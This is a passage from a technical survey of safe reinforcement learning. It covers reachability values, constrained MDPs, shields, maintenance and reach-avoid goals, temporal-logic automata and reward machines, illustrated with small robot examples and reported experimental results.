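Before researchers applied reinforcement learning to this problem, they used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes safety values on a grid of states. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. The values can also be wrong between grid points. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) warn that some standard algorithms can classify unsafe states as safe no matter how fine the grid is. Their method computes guaranteed bounds on the value in each cell and splits the cells that the bounds leave undecided. They tested it on systems with up to five variables.

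Neural networks can handle far more variables, but without such bounds. The standard updates also pass information about danger back only one step at a time. If the braking robot's estimates start out equal to h, the first round of updates raises the value at distance 3 and speed 3 from −2 to 0, and only the second raises it to 1. When a fall comes a hundred steps after the mistake that caused it, the learner needs many such rounds, and each relies on an estimate that may be wrong.

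*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead by drawing a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1 − λ), and taking the worst signal the robot encountered over those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the current estimate of what happens afterwards. Keeping δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and moving λ towards 1 makes the answer accurate, so the designer no longer has to trade contraction against accuracy with a single γ.

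They tested this on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints, which had to keep its balance on flat or rough ground or avoid balls thrown at it. The task was to predict whether the robot's already trained walking policy would fail. The table compares λ = 0.99 with the one-step discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. "Warning time" is how much warning each method gave, as a share of the longest possible warning, and "missed" is the share of states leading to failure that it classified as safe.

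| Test | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, one-step | Missed, λ-Reachability | Missed, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

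A version of Chen and colleagues' method with λ = 0, which looks only one step ahead, did almost as badly in simulation as the older method. This suggests that the short lookahead was the main problem, rather than the form of discounting. On the real robot, the new method still missed between a fifth and a third of the doomed states. On real flat ground, a shorter lookahead of about two steps gave the best warning time, 84.26%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict from simulated experience. So far, the method only evaluates a given policy and doesn't produce a safer one.

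### Penalties and cost budgets

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty P from the reward whenever one occurs. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to the reward but has a 1% risk of a crash. Taking it changes the expected return by 0.5 − 0.01P, so only a penalty above 50 deters the agent. If the risk is 0.1%, the penalty has to exceed 500. In general, the penalty has to exceed 0.5 divided by the risk, which grows without limit as the risk approaches zero, so no fixed penalty deters the agent under all dynamics.

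Delay raises the required penalty further. If the shortcut carries a 1% risk of a crash 100 steps later, the penalty has to exceed about 137 at γ = 0.99. But a very large penalty makes the robot too cautious. At P = 500, a job that is worth 1 and carries an unavoidable 1% risk has a net expected loss of 4, so the robot doesn't do it.

In a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), the designer sets a limit on harm instead of choosing how heavily to penalize it. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. Algorithms usually do this with a penalty equal to the cost multiplied by a factor that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance how risky the shortcut is.

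But the budget applies to an average. If it is 0.005 expected crashes per run, the best policy takes the shortcut with a 1% crash risk on a random half of its runs, and the risk on those runs is twice the budget. Yu and colleagues object that an expected total also spreads danger at one moment over a whole trajectory. A self-driving car has to keep its distance from other cars at every step, and a large average distance does not make up for one collision. A budget of zero would forbid violations, but no policy could be under budget, so the self-adjusting factor could only rise.

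Yu and colleagues replace the budget with a state-wise constraint. They look for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy V^π(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in the feasible set, where V^π is the safety value defined earlier. From states outside this set, a violation is inevitable, so the policy minimises it. Each state has its own multiplier. No policy can satisfy the constraints for infeasible states, so the algorithm caps their multipliers, which would otherwise grow without limit.

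In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) combine the task and safety objectives in a single value function. They use a safety signal that is positive when the agent is safe, and cap the value of the task at the safety value of the current policy. When the safety value is higher than the task value, the cap has no effect and the agent pursues its task. Near danger, the cap limits the agent's value, and the agent can increase it only by becoming safer. In their theory, which covers finite sets of states, learning converges to a policy that keeps the agent safe at all times. In experiments with neural networks, they report near-zero violations. Because the cap compares safety with reward directly, they have to scale the safety signal to the size of the task's returns, which brings back some of the tuning that a penalty requires.

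### Shields

All of these methods let the agent make mistakes while it learns. A shield prevents them by blocking any action that could lead out of the feasible set. At distance 7 and speed 3, the braking robot may keep its speed, because it can still stop from distance 4. At distance 6, keeping its speed would take it to distance 3, which is too close to stop, so the shield allows only braking. By definition, every state in the feasible set has at least one permitted action, so the set is invariant under any policy that the shield permits, including a half-trained one.

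*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a test of a closely related idea on a quadrotor. A safety controller takes over only when the computed guarantee requires it or when new observations reduce confidence in that guarantee. The quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

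Such a controller can produce jerky motion. Rao and colleagues note that if the task policy doesn't account for safety, it keeps pushing against the boundary and the safety controller keeps forcing it back.

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, a shield also needs a specification of which states violate the condition and a model of which states might follow each action, and how likely each one is. It needs these only for the parts of the environment that matter for safety, so the braking robot's shield needs a model of its brakes but not of its delivery schedule. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement for exact probabilities. Its method estimates each probability from samples, puts a confidence interval around it, and builds a shield that works for the worst probabilities within those intervals.

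Their shield can allow some risk. The designer specifies a safety formula and the highest acceptable probability of violating it, and the shield tracks how much of this allowance is left. Suppose the delivery robot may touch the wet floor with probability at most 0.2. Its first move, off the start tile, has a 0.1 chance of a skid. If the robot stays dry, its remaining allowance is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11. That is just enough for the move off the depot, which leaves about 0.01. From then on, the shield allows any move except one that starts from a tile next to the wet floor.

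Suppose the skid probability is unknown and the robot has skidded on 20 of 200 moves. A 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.06 to 0.15. At the upper bound of 0.15, the first move leaves an allowance of about 0.06, so the shield lets the robot reach the depot but not leave it. With more samples the interval narrows, and eventually the shield permits the whole route.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with the chosen level of confidence, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk below the limit during and after training. They compared it with shields that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, in three simulated environments with two variants each, using from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety requirement throughout, while the others often violated it with small and moderate numbers of samples, though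 they frequently earned good rewards. The measurements are fairly coarse because each uses 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs.

The method still requires a finite description of the safety-relevant states and samples of every action in each of them. It also requires knowledge of either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. In one environment, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

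Gathering samples can itself be dangerous. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) needed examples of failure to learn when a robot arm was about to fail at a task, so they built a simulated copy of the arm's workspace from 100 photographs. They ran about 500 disturbed trials per task, of which about 40% failed. From these they learned to predict the smallest safety margin the arm would encounter, and they steered the real arm back when the predicted margin approached zero. They offer only empirical assurance, for conditions close to those in the simulation, such as objects displaced by up to 5 cm.

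### Reactive and proactive maintenance

When a condition is bound to fail now and then, the agent has to restore it. This kind of maintenance has a longer history in agent programming than in reinforcement learning, particularly in work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among plans using explicit beliefs and goals. A BDI agent drops an achievement goal once it has achieved it, but keeps a maintenance goal and acts whenever the condition needs attention. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) covers both kinds of goal in one account of how an agent manages its goals.

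This literature follows *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) in distinguishing two ways to maintain a condition. A reactive agent waits until the condition is false and then adopts a recovery goal. A proactive agent predicts that the condition will become false and acts to prevent it. Suppose the delivery robot has to keep its battery above 20%. A reactive robot drives to the charger when the battery has dropped to 20%. A proactive robot predicts that the next delivery would take the battery down to 15%, and charges first.

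Here p means "the battery is above 20%". The reactive robot can't satisfy G p if it ever has to act, because it acts only after a violation. At best it satisfies G F p, and only if it has enough charge left to reach the charger. The proactive robot can satisfy G p if it predicts well enough whether the next step still leaves a way to keep p true, which is in effect what the safety value measures. It makes unnecessary trips to the charger if its predictions are too pessimistic and behaves like the reactive robot if they are too optimistic.

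### Maintenance when the environment interferes

Some lapses are beyond the agent's control. Baral, Eiter and colleagues, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, give the example of a customer service department that has to keep its inbox empty. G empty is too strong because new messages will arrive. They argue that G F empty is often too strong too. If messages arrive faster than the agent can answer them, the inbox never becomes empty, and a diligent agent fails the formula just as an idle one would. The formula can't distinguish the two agents because an ordinary trajectory doesn't record whether the agent or the environment caused each change.

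Their alternative is **k-maintainability**. An agent k-maintains a condition if it makes the condition true within k steps whenever the environment does not interfere for that long. In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, Baral and Eiter first collect every state the system can reach through the agent's policy, the environment's actions, or both. They then require the policy alone to reach a desired state within k steps from each of these states.

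For example, suppose an inbox holds at most three messages and the agent answers one per step. The agent 3-maintains an empty inbox, because three undisturbed steps are always enough to clear it. But if two messages are waiting and a new one arrives after every answer, the inbox never empties. The guarantee is only useful if the environment regularly leaves the agent undisturbed for at least k steps. By contrast, the requirement "whenever the inbox is not empty, it is empty again within 3 steps" must be met even when new messages arrive during those steps.

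Baral and Eiter's example also shows why lost states matter. An agent starts in state b and has the goal of reaching h. Repeating one action takes it from b to c, then to d, then to h, so this policy is 3-maintaining. Now suppose the action can also lead from c to another state, f, from which the environment can move the agent into a dead end, g. No value of k is large enough then, because the agent might get stuck in g. If the agent gains an action in g that leads to f or h, it can 3-maintain the goal again, since it needs at most two steps from g and three from b.

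To find such a policy, their algorithm determines whether the agent can be sure of reaching a desired state within i steps, for each state and each i up to k. It rules out states from which the agent cannot be sure of doing so within k steps, along with any state from which the environment could push the agent into one of them. If a required starting state is ruled out, no policy exists. Otherwise, the algorithm builds a policy from the states that remain. The running time is polynomial in the number of states. But when states are described by variables, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Baral and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete in this case.

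## Reaching a target while staying safe

A delivery robot that never leaves the start tile satisfies every avoidance goal in the example, so a shield would not intervene, but the robot never delivers a parcel. A robot that only has to reach the depot may take the shortest route, across the wet floor. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, point out both failures and argue that an agent has to learn safety and liveness together.

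Solving the two problems separately and combining the answers isn't enough. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. At each step it can stay in place or move one cell left or right.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | empty | wet floor | empty | empty | depot |
| Can the robot reach the depot at all? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Can it stay dry forever? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
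| Can it reach the depot dry? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

From cell 1 the robot can stay dry or reach the depot, but not both.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. If the braking robot is at distance 3 and speed 3, and its target is the last cell before the wall, it is certain to crash, so it is outside the feasible set. But it passes through the target cell one step before it hits the wall, so it reaches the target without an earlier violation.

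### The reach-avoid value

A **reach-avoid goal** requires the agent to reach a target without violating a constraint on the way, as in ¬wet U depot. Besides the safety signal h(s), which is positive when the constraint is violated, the designer needs a target signal ℓ(s) that is zero or negative at the target and positive elsewhere. In the corridor, let ℓ be −1 at the depot and 1 elsewhere, and let h be 1 on the wet floor and −1 elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues score a trajectory as follows:

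payoff = min over τ of max{ℓ(s_τ), h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(s_τ)}

For each step τ, the maximum is zero or negative only if the robot is at the target at that step and has violated nothing so far. The minimum then picks the best τ, so a single clean arrival is enough. The best achievable payoff from each state satisfies a relative of the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = max{h(s), min{ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′)}}

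The inner minimum lets the robot either treat its current position as its arrival at the target or continue. The outer maximum makes a current safety violation count as failure in either case. States with V(s) ≤ 0 are those from which the robot can reach the target safely.

We can solve the equation for the corridor by first giving every cell the value max{ℓ, h}, as if the run ended there, and then updating all the cells repeatedly.

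| Updates | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Success spreads back from the depot by one cell per update and stops at the wet floor.

Like the safety Bellman equation, this one has false solutions, such as a value of −1 in cell 1. Hsu and colleagues remove them with the same kind of discounting that Fisac and colleagues used:

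V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ℓ(s), h(s)} + γ max{h(s), min{ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′)}}

In a corridor with a clear path, this gives a cell n steps from the depot the value 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the value becomes positive beyond 68 steps, so the learner marks cells as failures even though it could succeed from them. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact discounted solution never makes the opposite error of marking a state as a success when it is not. The discounted safety value, by contrast, can make a doomed state look safe. Under mild technical conditions, the set of predicted successes grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1.

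### Early results with neural networks

That guarantee covers exact solutions but not a neural network's estimates of them. Hsu and colleagues trained networks on several simulated tasks and compared each prediction with what happened when the robot followed the learned policy. A false success is a state where the network predicted success but the policy failed, and a false failure is the reverse.

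| Task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker against defender | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The cars drove at constant speed and had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. In the last task, one car had to reach a target before a second car caught it.

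For the single cars, Hsu and colleagues reduced the false-success rate to zero by simulating the learned policy from the current state and counting the state as a success only if the simulation succeeded, rather than relying on the network's prediction. This check is only as accurate as the simulator. With an opponent, it also depends on the opponent's policy, and their learned defender was not optimal. They took starting states from which the attacker won the simulated game and tried 59,049 fixed sequences of defensive moves on each. In 33% of those states, the attacker failed against at least one sequence.

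They also compared the reach-avoid payoff with an ordinary sum of costs that rewarded arrival and penalized collisions. The task was to steer a point that always moves upwards past obstacles and into a target. The summed costs worked well only with a suitable penalty. With two thin obstacles in the way, that approach failed to steer the point around them from the region below, even when a collision ended the training episode.

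All these equations assume that each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, a natural aim is to maximise the probability of reaching the target by a deadline without an earlier violation. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that an expected sum of rewards can equal this probability exactly, so standard learning algorithms apply. For example, the agent can receive a reward of 1 only for reaching the target, with the run ending at the target, at a violation or at the deadline. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its expected value is the probability of success.

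### Putting the goal off forever

A robot that acts on the undiscounted values for the corridor may never deliver anything, even though those values are correct. Suppose it is in cell 3 and picks an action that leads to a state with the lowest value. Moving right leads to cell 4, which has the value −1. Staying leads to cell 3, which also has the value −1 because the robot could still go to the depot later. If it breaks the tie by staying, it faces the same choice at the next step, so it can wait forever while success remains possible at every step.

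*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows that the problem arises even with two states, when the agent can move to either one at any step and one of them is the target it must eventually reach. The problem doesn't arise for avoidance. The paper proves that always choosing an action with the best value is optimal for G p. This goal requires only that the robot satisfy the constraint at every step, whereas a robot with a delivery to make can keep the depot within reach at every step without delivering anything.

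Discounting breaks the tie. With Hsu and colleagues' version at γ = 0.9, cell 4 has the value −0.8 and cell 3 has −0.62, so the robot moves right. However, this version treats distant targets as unreachable. El-Hajj and colleagues avoid this by discounting the signal itself. In a discrete version of their method for the corridor, a cell n steps from the depot has the value −γⁿ, which is negative at any distance and falls as the robot gets closer. But at γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, the value is only about −0.007, and a network could easily get the sign wrong.

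So and colleagues keep the undiscounted values and add a timer. Each row of the update table also gives the values for a robot with only that row's number of steps left. With two steps left in cell 3, moving right leads to cell 4 with one step left, where the value is −1. Staying leads to cell 3 with one step left, where the value is 1, so the two actions no longer tie. They start the timer at what they call the optimal witness time, the shortest deadline that still allows the best possible score. This is 2 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4.

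The resulting policy needs history because its actions depend on how much time is left. For a simple target like the depot, So and colleagues prove that a version without memory is also optimal. This version recomputes the shortest deadline in each state, as if the run had just begun there.

History matters more when the signals measure how well the robot does rather than just whether it succeeds. The overall score can't be better than the worst safety signal so far, so a robot that has already had a close call gains nothing by waiting to reach a better position within the target. The version with memory takes this into account. In one example, both versions get the same overall score, but the version with memory gets it in two steps, while the other takes four and finishes in a better position.

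### From one target to whole formulas

The same approach works for goals with several stages. For F(parcel ∧ F depot), So and colleagues would first compute the value of F depot, then use "at the parcel tile, with the depot still within reach" as the target of the first stage. The robot follows the first-stage policy until it reaches that target, then switches to the policy for F depot. For a goal that recurs forever, such as G F charger, each arrival starts the same problem again. If there are several recurring targets, the policy visits them in a fixed rotation.

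They prove that policies built this way are optimal for a large class of formulas, assuming that actions have deterministic outcomes and the signals take finitely many values. The class includes G p when p concerns single states, until-formulas whose second part is itself in the class, and many combinations of until, always and recurring goals. But it limits what can appear inside "always". For example, they cannot rewrite formulas like G(stop → F(parcel ∧ F charger)), which means "after any stop signal, visit the parcel tile and then the charger", into the class.

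Their values can also be used to filter another policy's actions, like a shield. The filter allows an action if the whole formula remains achievable afterwards, and otherwise replaces it. This keeps success possible but does not guarantee it, because the other policy may postpone the goal forever without triggering the filter. If every "until" and "eventually" has a deadline, the filter does guarantee success, because waiting too long is then a violation that it can prevent.

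So and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated agents that had to stay exactly two cells apart while collecting equipment and working at a site. One agent's own policy was to get coffee or tea. The pair still completed the task with a filter for the whole formula, but became deadlocked with a filter for the safety part alone. In a test with a small real drone, the full filter completed the task, while the safety filter only kept the drone safe. Each demonstration covers a single task, and both formulas include recurring goals without deadlines, to which the guarantee of success does not apply.

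### Staying safe after arrival

A reach-avoid goal requires safety only until the agent reaches the target, so the braking robot can succeed and then hit the wall. A **reach-always-avoid** goal, such as G ¬wet ∧ F depot, requires safety afterwards as well.

Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, illustrate the difference with a simulated drug treatment. The drug enters the blood and leaves through the kidneys. The patient's total exposure must reach a therapeutic level, while the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic level. A reach-avoid controller raised the concentration in the blood quickly and met its target, but the concentration in the kidneys later became toxic. Stopping the infusion as soon as the patient reached the therapeutic level did not prevent this, because the drug already in the blood still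 had to pass through the kidneys. A reach-always-avoid controller met both requirements.

Computing the reach-always-avoid value takes three steps:

1. Compute the safety value V_safe(s), ignoring the target.
2. Replace the target signal with max{ℓ(s), V_safe(s)}, so that a state counts as the target only if the agent can stay safe from there.
3. Solve the reach-avoid problem with the new target signal.

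The braking robot's original target is to be in the last cell before the wall, at any speed. If the robot is in that cell at speed 2, a crash is certain, so the safety value is 1 and the state no longer counts as an arrival. Speed 1 still counts because the robot can stop, which makes the safety value 0. A robot at speed 3 therefore fails from distance 3 but succeeds from distance 4, where it has room to brake.

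*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proves that this split is exact for an agent acting alone. It also introduces a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, built around the split, and reports that this version beat several other methods on success, safety and speed.

### Several targets, and an opponent

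The same paper also splits up the goal of reaching two targets in either order. The agent first aims for a new target, which consists of the states where it is at one of the original targets and can still reach the other. Reaching each target at some point is different from trying to satisfy both conditions at once. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a cell where two proteins must each exceed a threshold at some point, but the proteins bind to each other and become inactive. A controller that tried to raise both together failed, while one that coordinated their production over time succeeded.

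In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a broad class of temporal-logic goals. They break the value of a complex goal into a graph of simpler values, each with a known Bellman equation, and train policies for the whole graph. They tested the method on herding and delivery tasks with a team of real drones and a four-legged robot.

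Splitting the problem can still leave many value functions to compute. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives algorithms for any number of targets. Visiting N targets in a fixed order requires N value functions. If the agent may choose the order, the algorithm computes one for every non-empty set of targets still to visit, or 1,023 for ten targets.

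Some splits also fail when an opponent or a worst-case disturbance influences the outcome. An agent acting alone can reach two targets, A and B, exactly when it can reach A and then B, or B and then A. But suppose a current carries a boat either left, through A and then B, or right, through B and then A. The boat will visit both targets but can't guarantee either order, so taking the better of the two ordered values would wrongly predict failure. A split based on whether the boat is at one target with the other still within reach remains exact.

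For goals with successive stages, Hirsch and colleagues prove that the three-step method works against an opponent if delaying the next stage never makes the task easier. This condition can fail when the next stage adds a new obstacle. In their counterexample, the agent can visit the first target early or late, and the obstacle matters only after the visit that counts as completing the first stage. One of the two visits always works, but which one depends on what the opponent does next. The three-step method has to evaluate each visit when it happens, so it predicts failure even though the agent is certain to succeed.

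The agent switches from one stage to the next by comparing values, for instance when the target signal is at least as good as the safety value. Hirsch and colleagues warn that these switches may go wrong when the learned values are inaccurate, as they often are in reinforcement learning.

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) presents a different extension, which adds a condition on the final moment of a run. It covers goals such as "reach the depot dry, or else stay dry until the end of the shift". This is useful when the target may be out of reach and waiting safely is acceptable.

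### Stopping at the target

A **stabilise-avoid** goal requires the agent to reach a target safely and then remain there. Suppose the braking robot has to stop at distance 2 from the wall. From distance 4 at speed 3, it can pass through distance 2 while braking and stop safely at distance 1, which is enough for a reach-always-avoid goal. To stop at distance 2, it would have to start at least one cell further back.

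The designer can split this problem too, by first computing the states from which the robot can stay in the target cell forever and then making those states the target of a reach-avoid problem. The "eventually always" formulas in So and colleagues' class have this structure. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) applies discounted values to the same kind of goal.

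### Getting there cheaply

Any policy with a reach-avoid value of zero or less succeeds, but some use far more energy than others. Rewarding arrival and subtracting a penalty for each move discourages wasted energy, but it can again make idling the robot's best choice. If delivery earns a reward of 1 and each move subtracts β, a robot two moves from the depot does better by staying put whenever β is above 0.5.

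*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) makes arrival a requirement instead. It adds to the state a flag that records any past violation and a budget that shrinks with each cost. The agent succeeds if it reaches the target without a violation and within the budget. The method, RC-PPO, learns a policy for a range of budgets and then searches for the smallest budget that still leads to success. In the corridor, with a cost of 1 per move, the smallest budget from cell 3 is 2.

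On simulated tasks that included a pendulum, walking robots and a quadrotor in wind, RC-PPO reached the target about as often as the best competing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. On the pendulum, it saved energy by swinging back and forth for longer before reaching the top. With the quadrotor, it moved downwind first and arrived sooner. RC-PPO also beat every trade-off that So, Ge and Fan got by training ordinary PPO with many different weights on reward and cost. They ran this test to check that the competing methods had not simply used poor settings. They also prove, for a simple example, that no choice of weights gives the best policy.

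The theory behind the method assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, but the method still had the lowest costs in tests with noisy controls. It can also give the same score to two policies that miss the target, even if only one stays safe. The agent may therefore have no incentive to stay safe when it can't reach the target.

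## Automata and reward machines: adding memory to a goal

RC-PPO adds a flag for past violations and a shrinking budget to the state. So and colleagues' policies keep a timer, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield tracks its remaining risk allowance. Researchers worked out by hand what each agent had to remember. If the goal is an LTL formula, a program can do this by translating the formula into an **automaton** whose memory states track how much of the goal remains.

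### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose the delivery robot has to collect the parcel, then take it to the depot, and never touch the wet floor. The formula is F(parcel ∧ F depot) ∧ G ¬wet. Two identities split "eventually" and "always" into a part about the current step and a part about the steps after it:

F φ = φ ∨ X F φ

G φ = φ ∧ X G φ

A program can use these to rewrite the formula at every step, keeping only what later steps still have to satisfy. When the robot reaches the parcel tile, F(parcel ∧ F depot) becomes F depot ∨ F(parcel ∧ F depot). This simplifies to F depot, because the second option also requires a later visit to the depot. G ¬wet is unchanged, so F depot ∧ G ¬wet remains. Once the robot reaches the depot, only G ¬wet remains. If the robot touches the wet floor, the formula becomes "false", and no later step can change that.

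Only four different formulas can remain, so the automaton needs four memory states. Each cell in the table gives the next memory state after the robot enters a tile. The automaton also gives a reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 for everything else.

| Memory state | What remains | Parcel tile | Depot | Wet floor | Other tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *fetch* | F(parcel ∧ F depot) ∧ G ¬wet | *deliver* | *fetch* | *failed* | *fetch* |
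| *deliver* | F depot ∧ G ¬wet | *deliver* | *done*, reward 1 | *failed* | *deliver* |
| *done* | G ¬wet | *done* | *done* | *failed* | *done* |
| *failed* | false | *failed* | *failed* | *failed* | *failed* |

Here is what happens on the robot's two routes.

| Step | Dry route | Memory state | Reward | Wet route | Memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | *fetch* | – | start | *fetch* | – |
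| 1 | parcel | *deliver* | 0 | wet floor | *failed* | 0 |
| 2 | depot | *done* | 1 | depot | *failed* | 0 |
| 3 | charger | *done* | 0 | parcel | *failed* | 0 |
| 4 | charger | *done* | 0 | empty | *failed* | 0 |
| 5 | charger | *done* | 0 | charger | *failed* | 0 |

### The product MDP

The reward for entering the depot depends on whether the robot has already been to the parcel tile, so it is not Markov in the robot's own state. The **product MDP** solves this by making the memory state u part of the state. Its states are pairs (s, u), and its transition probabilities are

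P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the memory state that follows u when the agent enters s′, and 0 otherwise.

The next pair and the reward now depend only on the current pair and the action, so any standard learning algorithm applies. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the same remedy for formulas about finite trajectories. The robot has 12 states of its own (six tiles, with the stop signal on or off), so the product has 48. The policy can choose different actions on the same tile, such as driving from the depot to the parcel tile in *fetch* but to the charger in *done*.

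In the product, the final state alone distinguishes the robot's two routes, because one ends in (charger, *done*) and the other in (charger, *failed*). This requires an accurate labelling function, since one false report of a parcel would put the robot in *deliver* too early.

### Reward machines

A designer can also write such an automaton directly, without starting from a formula. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a **reward machine** as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, given a set of propositions:

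- U is a finite set of memory states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. (It has nothing to do with the operator F.)
- δᵤ gives the next memory state for each memory state and each set of true propositions.
- δᵣ gives a reward function for each memory state, which then scores the agent's latest step.

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ returns a number that depends only on the memory state and the true propositions, as in the robot's table. A machine with one memory state can express any ordinary Markov reward function. Because the rewards are fixed numbers, a simple reward machine cannot represent a mine where the same ore fetches a different price each day. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises the definition to allow random rewards.

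The choice of terminal states affects the goal. *RM-VLM* (2026) gives every machine one accepting and one rejecting end state, and the episode ends at either. If the robot's machine ends the episode at *done*, driving through a puddle after the delivery can't reduce the robot's return. The goal becomes ¬wet U (parcel ∧ (¬wet U depot)), which is weaker than the original formula. To enforce G ¬wet, the episode has to continue after *done*, and a later violation has to reduce the return.

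### Learning with a reward machine

An ordinary learner sees only the rewards. If it can also see the machine that produces them, it can learn from far fewer steps, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe several ways to do this. They start from Q-learning, which estimates the return q(s, u, a) that the agent will get if it takes action a in the pair (s, u) and acts optimally afterwards. Each step moves the estimate towards

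r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), with the maximum over the next action a′.

Plain Q-learning on the product makes one such update per step. Suppose the robot drives from the charger to the depot while its memory state is *fetch*. It gets no reward and learns only that this move did not help it collect the parcel. But the machine also specifies that the same move in *deliver* would have earned a reward of 1 and changed the memory state to *done*. *Counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM) therefore uses every real step to create one experience for each non-terminal memory state, and learns from all of them, so the robot may already know the way to the depot when it first picks up a parcel.

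This is valid for the same reason that hindsight relabelling is. The memory state affects which action the agent picks but not how the environment responds. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their earlier algorithm, QRM, keeps a separate value function for each memory state and updates all of them at each step. CRM and QRM are identical when the values are stored in tables. With neural networks, CRM trains one large network and QRM trains several small ones.

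A third method, HRM, trains a small policy for each transition between memory states, such as "get from *fetch* to *deliver*", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns quickly, but each small policy is trained without regard to what comes next. If there are two coffee machines, the agent goes to the nearer one, even if the other is on the way to the office.

The last method is **potential-based shaping**, which adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each step. The potential Φ assigns a number to each memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute it by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can pick any transition, and setting Φ to minus the best return from each memory state. If the robot's machine ends the episode at both *done* and *failed*, and γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 for *fetch*, −1 for *deliver* and 0 for the two terminal states.

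| Transition | Original reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remain in *fetch* | 0 | 0.09 |
| *fetch* to *deliver* | 0 | 0 |
| Remain in *deliver* | 0 | 0.10 |
| *deliver* to *done* | 1 | 1 |
| *fetch* to *failed* | 0 | 0.90 |
| *deliver* to *failed* | 0 | 1 |

The robot gets slightly more per step once it has the parcel, which encourages it to collect one. It also gets 0.9 for driving straight into the puddle. The added rewards don't change which policy is best, because their discounted total is 0.9 on every trajectory. For example, a robot that idles in *fetch* forever collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. But a half-trained agent hasn't learned this yet and may favor the immediate bonus for failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out this problem and explain that the method can't give good and bad terminal states different potentials.

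### The first experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with plain learning on the product in four simulated settings. Both CRM and HRM beat the plain learner in every experiment.

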